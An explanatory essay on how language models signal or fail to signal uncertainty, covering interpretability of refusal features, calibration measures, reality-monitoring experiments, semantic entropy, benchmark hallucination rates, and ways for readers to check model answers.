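Researchers found a group of features in the activations that represent being unable to answer. In the assistant, these features are active by default. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress them, and the model then answers. If the name is unfamiliar, the default features stay active and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model said fairly consistently that he played chess. This shows that the features help cause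 the model to answer or decline.

The same arrangement can produce a hallucination. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, though the model couldn't recall one of his papers. Reder and Ritter's participants made a similar mistake when they recognised the numbers and assumed they knew the answer. This account covers a few examples in detail, all from one small model, and we can't infer from it how many hallucinations start this way.

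### Confidence and accuracy

Psychologists call the monitoring of one's own thinking metacognition, and often measure it by comparing people's confidence with their accuracy. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) applies two of these measures to models. The first is calibration. If a well-calibrated speaker gives a hundred answers with 75 percent confidence, about 75 of them are right. The second is sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A student who knows she usually gets 70 percent of questions right, and reports 70 percent confidence every time, has perfect calibration but no sensitivity, because her confidence is the same whether she is right or wrong.

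Computer scientists often summarise poor calibration in one number. They group answers by confidence and compute:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between confidence and accuracy)

Suppose a model gives 60 of 100 answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 45 of those right, or 75 percent. It gives the other 40 with 60 percent confidence and gets 20 right, or 50 percent. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. The model is overconfident in both groups, but its confidence is still useful because the answers it is surer of are right more often. Someone who knew these figures could read "90 percent" as 75 percent, but could not correct the student's confidence ratings this way.

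Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking the model to state it in words or by reading the probabilities the model computes. For a multiple-choice question, they compare the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. For an open question, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "true". Steyvers and Peters report that confidence taken from probabilities consistently separates right answers from wrong ones better than confidence stated in words. In one multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5 was overconfident, but a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

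So models have some information about their likely errors that they don't express in their text. Training may be partly responsible, because developers train assistants to give answers people prefer, and people tend to rate answers lower when they express doubt. Steyvers and Peters note that people and models both tend to be overconfident when given the same tasks, and that their confidence can be about equally good at identifying errors.

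Other researchers deny that models do this at all. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) write that "LLMs lack metacognition entirely". In their view, a model has no internal monitor for uncertainty or error, and the "I'm not sure" it writes is just another likely phrase. They add that a model always has to predict something, whereas people can withhold judgement.

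A model must always produce a token, but it can produce the tokens for "I don't know". In the case of Michael Batkin, changing a signal inside the model changed whether it declined, which suggests that such phrases can reflect an internal signal. The GPT-3.5 probabilities also contained some information about errors, since they were useful for finding them.

A weaker version of the claim, that models have only a crude signal of what they know, is more plausible. The signal for a familiar name doesn't depend on checking an answer against evidence, and it can be strong when the answer is wrong. Steyvers and Peters also point out that human confidence is usually thought to depend on a second representation that evaluates the first, which models may not form unless prompted to. But Reder and Ritter's participants also relied on familiarity, so the crudeness of the signal doesn't show that models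 lack one.

### Heard voices

People can be confident about a memory and wrong about its source. Telling what you perceived from what you imagined is called reality monitoring. According to a theory by Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye, people infer a memory's source from its qualities. As Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard explain in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail, while memories of imagined ones contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. For example, remembering the cold key in your hand is better evidence that you locked the door than remembering that you told yourself to lock it.

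Some people hear voices when nobody is speaking, including many people with schizophrenia and some with no psychiatric illness. One influential theory, which the neuropsychologist Christopher Frith helped develop, is that the voice is the person's own inner speech, which they don't recognise as theirs. When people act, the brain normally predicts what the action will feel or sound like and dampens sensations that match, which is one reason it is hard to tickle yourself. If this prediction failed for inner speech, people might experience their own words as coming from somebody else.

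Several experiments fit this theory. In 2000, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues found that patients who heard voices, or felt that an outside force controlled their actions, rated their own touch about as ticklish as an experimenter's. Other people found their own touch less ticklish than the experimenter's. Louise Johns and colleagues had patients speak while hearing their own voice played back at a different pitch. Those who had hallucinations were more likely to say that the voice belonged to someone else. In a small 1987 study by Bick and Kinsbourne, most patients reported that the voices they heard stopped when they held their mouths wide open. This may be because an open mouth interferes with silent speech, but suggestion could also have produced the result.

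Critics object that the voices often don't sound like the hearer. They can have another person's accent, address the hearer as "you" and give orders. People also have plenty of thoughts they didn't intend without hearing them as voices, so a failed prediction can't be the whole explanation. Some voices repeat things said during a traumatic event, which makes them more like intrusive memories. A patient who attributes a distorted recording to a stranger may simply be quick to attribute anything ambiguous to an outside source.

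Ordinary inner speech can include other people's voices and imagined conversations, which weakens the first objection. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe condensed inner speech as holding a conversation's several points of view at once. Fernyhough has proposed that when stress expands this condensed speech into full sentences, the other speakers in it can suddenly seem foreign. The theory probably explains some voices better than others.

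### Whose word was it?

A model in a long conversation faces a similar problem. If it attributes something it made up to the user, it may treat a guess as a fact. Ranjan and colleagues tested whether models make this mistake, using word pairs from a study of reality monitoring in people.

In half the trials, the user's message contained two words, such as "bread" and "butter", and the model had to repeat the second. In the other half, the message contained only the first word, and the model had to generate a second. Either way, the second word appeared in the model's reply. The model then had to identify whether that word had come from the user or from itself, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

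The six models were five versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3, with between 12 and 70 billion weights, and a Llama 4 model that uses only part of its network for each token. When the question came straight after the pair, all six correctly identified their own words every time. They were less accurate on the user's words, ranging from about 48 percent for one small model to 100 percent. Often the error arose because a model had copied the user's word wrongly and then had to identify the source of the new word. The perfect score on the models' own words is also partly due to a bias, since a model that tends to attribute words to itself will rarely attribute its own words to the user.

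In the second experiment, each model went through 10 or 20 pairs before it was asked any questions about their source. Some conversations included feedback after each response on whether it was right.

| When the model was asked | Right about its own words | Right about the user's words |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the pair | 100% | 48% to 100%, depending on model and set-up |
| After a delay, without feedback | 38.46% | 76.34% |
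| After a delay, with feedback | 56.68% | 56.50% |

After a delay, the models did worse than chance at identifying who had said their own words, and much better on the user's. Most of this reflects a shift toward answering "the user", whichever answer was correct. A model that correctly identified 38 percent of its own words attributed the other 62 percent to the user, along with 76 percent of the user's words. Without feedback, one version of Gemma misattributed all of its own words in 376 of 400 conversations.

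To separate bias from a real ability to tell two sources apart, Ranjan and colleagues computed d′ (d-prime), a standard measure that is zero when a person or model has no such ability. Without feedback, most of the models scored near zero. The exception was Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, which reached about 2.0 in the shorter conversations. An unbiased model with that score would be right about 84 percent of the time.

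Feedback had odd effects. In the shorter conversations, Llama 3.3's score improved slightly, to 2.28, but its confidence became misleading. When one of its right judgements was paired with one of its wrong ones, the wrong one had the higher confidence about two times out of three. The smallest Gemma model's score fell below zero, which means it could partly tell the sources apart but labelled them the wrong way round. Across all the delayed tests, confidence was practically unrelated to whether a judgement was right.

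People doing similar tasks score well above chance but far from perfectly, and they also tend to attribute imagined words to an outside source. Ranjan and colleagues see the models' delayed results as consistent with Johnson and Raye's theory. But the likeness may be superficial. People have to reconstruct the source from whatever a memory still contains, whereas a model normally has the conversation in its input, including markers that show who wrote each message. A simple text search would get every answer right. The researchers also used the software's default limit on how much text a model could take in. If any conversations exceeded it, the models would have lost the earliest words and could only have guessed their source.

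These models are small compared with the leading ones, and Llama 3.3's better results are a reason not to generalise from the averages. But size alone doesn't explain the results, since Llama 4 did no better than some smaller models on several measures. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that performance may depend instead on how much of the network is active for each token. They also tested only single words at one temperature setting, so the 38 percent figure doesn't show how often a current chatbot would misattribute claims in an ordinary conversation.

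### Ten answers to one question

Another way to find out whether a model is guessing is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures this variation by sampling ten answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. A language model judges whether two answers imply each other, and if they do, they go into the same group. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as the same answer despite their different wording.

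They then computed the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

semantic entropy = −(sum over meanings of p × ln p)

Here p is the share of answers with a given meaning, and ln is the natural logarithm, so the result is in units called nats. If eight of ten answers mean the same thing and the other two each have a different meaning from all the rest, the entropy is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.1 × ln 0.1), or about 0.64 nats.

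| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 nats |
| 4, 3, 3 | 1.09 nats |
| All ten different | 2.30 nats |

The second and third rows both contain three meanings, but one meaning is clearly the most likely in the second row, while all three are about equally likely in the third. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would give an entropy of 1.10 nats, the maximum for three answers.

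Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79 percent of the time. The figure was 69 percent for entropy based on exact wording and about 70 percent when the model judged whether its own answer was true. The models dated from around 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues noted that self-judgement seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between self-judgement and semantic entropy may have narrowed.

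Checking longer texts takes more steps. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 minor public figures and extracted 150 factual claims. They generated questions that each claim would answer, asked GPT-4 each question three more times, and checked whether the new answers agreed with the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

The grouping can go wrong. When a model gave a television service's launch date sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the method counted these compatible answers as two meanings and so treated the model as uncertain. The more serious limit is that semantic entropy can't detect an error the model repeats. If the model learned a common misconception in training, it may give the same false answer ten times, and the entropy will be zero, as it would be if the answer were true. Farquhar and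 colleagues acknowledge this and claim to detect only arbitrary errors.

Steyvers and Peters point out that the psychologist Asher Koriat has a similar theory about people, in which confidence comes from how consistently the same answer comes to mind. If he is right, people can also be confident in an answer that is consistently wrong. Someone who has always believed a myth would feel sure of it because they never think of another answer.

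### How often current models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis regularly tests how often models answer wrongly when they could have declined. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions in areas such as law, health and software, and defines a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The rate leaves out right answers, so 59 percent doesn't mean that 59 percent of what a model says is false. The figures below come from that page and from two Artificial Analysis announcements of new results, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

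| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum effort) | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |

A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B is tiny and presumably can't answer most of the questions, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. A high rate doesn't imply ignorance either, since GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on the test. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 percent. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) is also the highest, at 67, because there are so few questions it doesn't know the answer to. These figures imply that it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrong, which is more than half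 of the 21 percent it didn't get right.

How often a model invents a fact instead of writing "I don't know" is largely up to its developers. Fabrication rates differ by a factor of almost fifteen among systems that presumably all write by sampling tokens. If that method fixed the rate, models with similar knowledge would fabricate at similar rates. Rates also change quickly within one company. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall in the rate from 92 percent to 51 percent with GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest rise in accuracy. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a drop of 38 percentage points from one Gemini model to the next. The rate can even vary within a single model, as it does for Gemini 4 Carbon between medium and high effort.

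The spread doesn't show whether Argon is better than Astra at recognizing what it doesn't know or merely more cautious. A model that declined half of all questions at random would give half as many wrong answers, but also half as many right ones. A model that better recognized what it didn't know would lose fewer right answers for the same reduction in wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon is a promising case because, at high effort, it led the test overall when its results came out in October, so it wasn't just refusing everything.

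### Checks that add information

Someone reading an ordinary answer can't see any of these signals. They do notice its tone, and tend to trust it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe experiments in which jurors in a mock trial found confident witnesses more credible, and people learned to discount a witness's misplaced confidence only with experience. Trusting a confident tone is reasonable between people, since someone who doesn't know the answer often hesitates. But an assistant's confident tone comes largely from training in style. If it sounds equally sure when it is right and when it is wrong, its tone is no evidence that a particular answer is right. Length and polish are no better as evidence, though Steyvers and Peters warn that they are especially likely to impress people who don't know the subject.

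Asking the same question again in a new conversation can help show whether a model is making up its answer. In the same conversation, the first answer is part of the model's input, which makes a matching answer more likely. If the model gives three different birthdays for the same person in three separate conversations, that is a good reason to believe none of them. Three matching answers could still be wrong, because the model may be repeating a falsehood it has learned.

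A different model gives a somewhat better second opinion, especially if it comes from another developer. But many models learned from much of the same text, so two of them can repeat the same myth for the same reason. Disagreement between them is more informative than agreement, because it shows that at least one is wrong.

To catch a repeated error, you need information that didn't come from the model. A reference in its answer doesn't count until someone has opened the source and found the claim there, because the model can invent a source as easily as a fact. Three websites count as one source if two of them copied the first. In a long conversation, you can find out who introduced a supposed fact by searching the earlier messages instead of asking the model.

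Some claims are better checked with a test than with a source. A calculator can check a sum and Lean can check a formal proof, and neither result depends on how the model arrived at its answer. Running a program shows whether it works on the cases you try. But if the same model wrote both the program and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding of the task, so a wrong program can pass.
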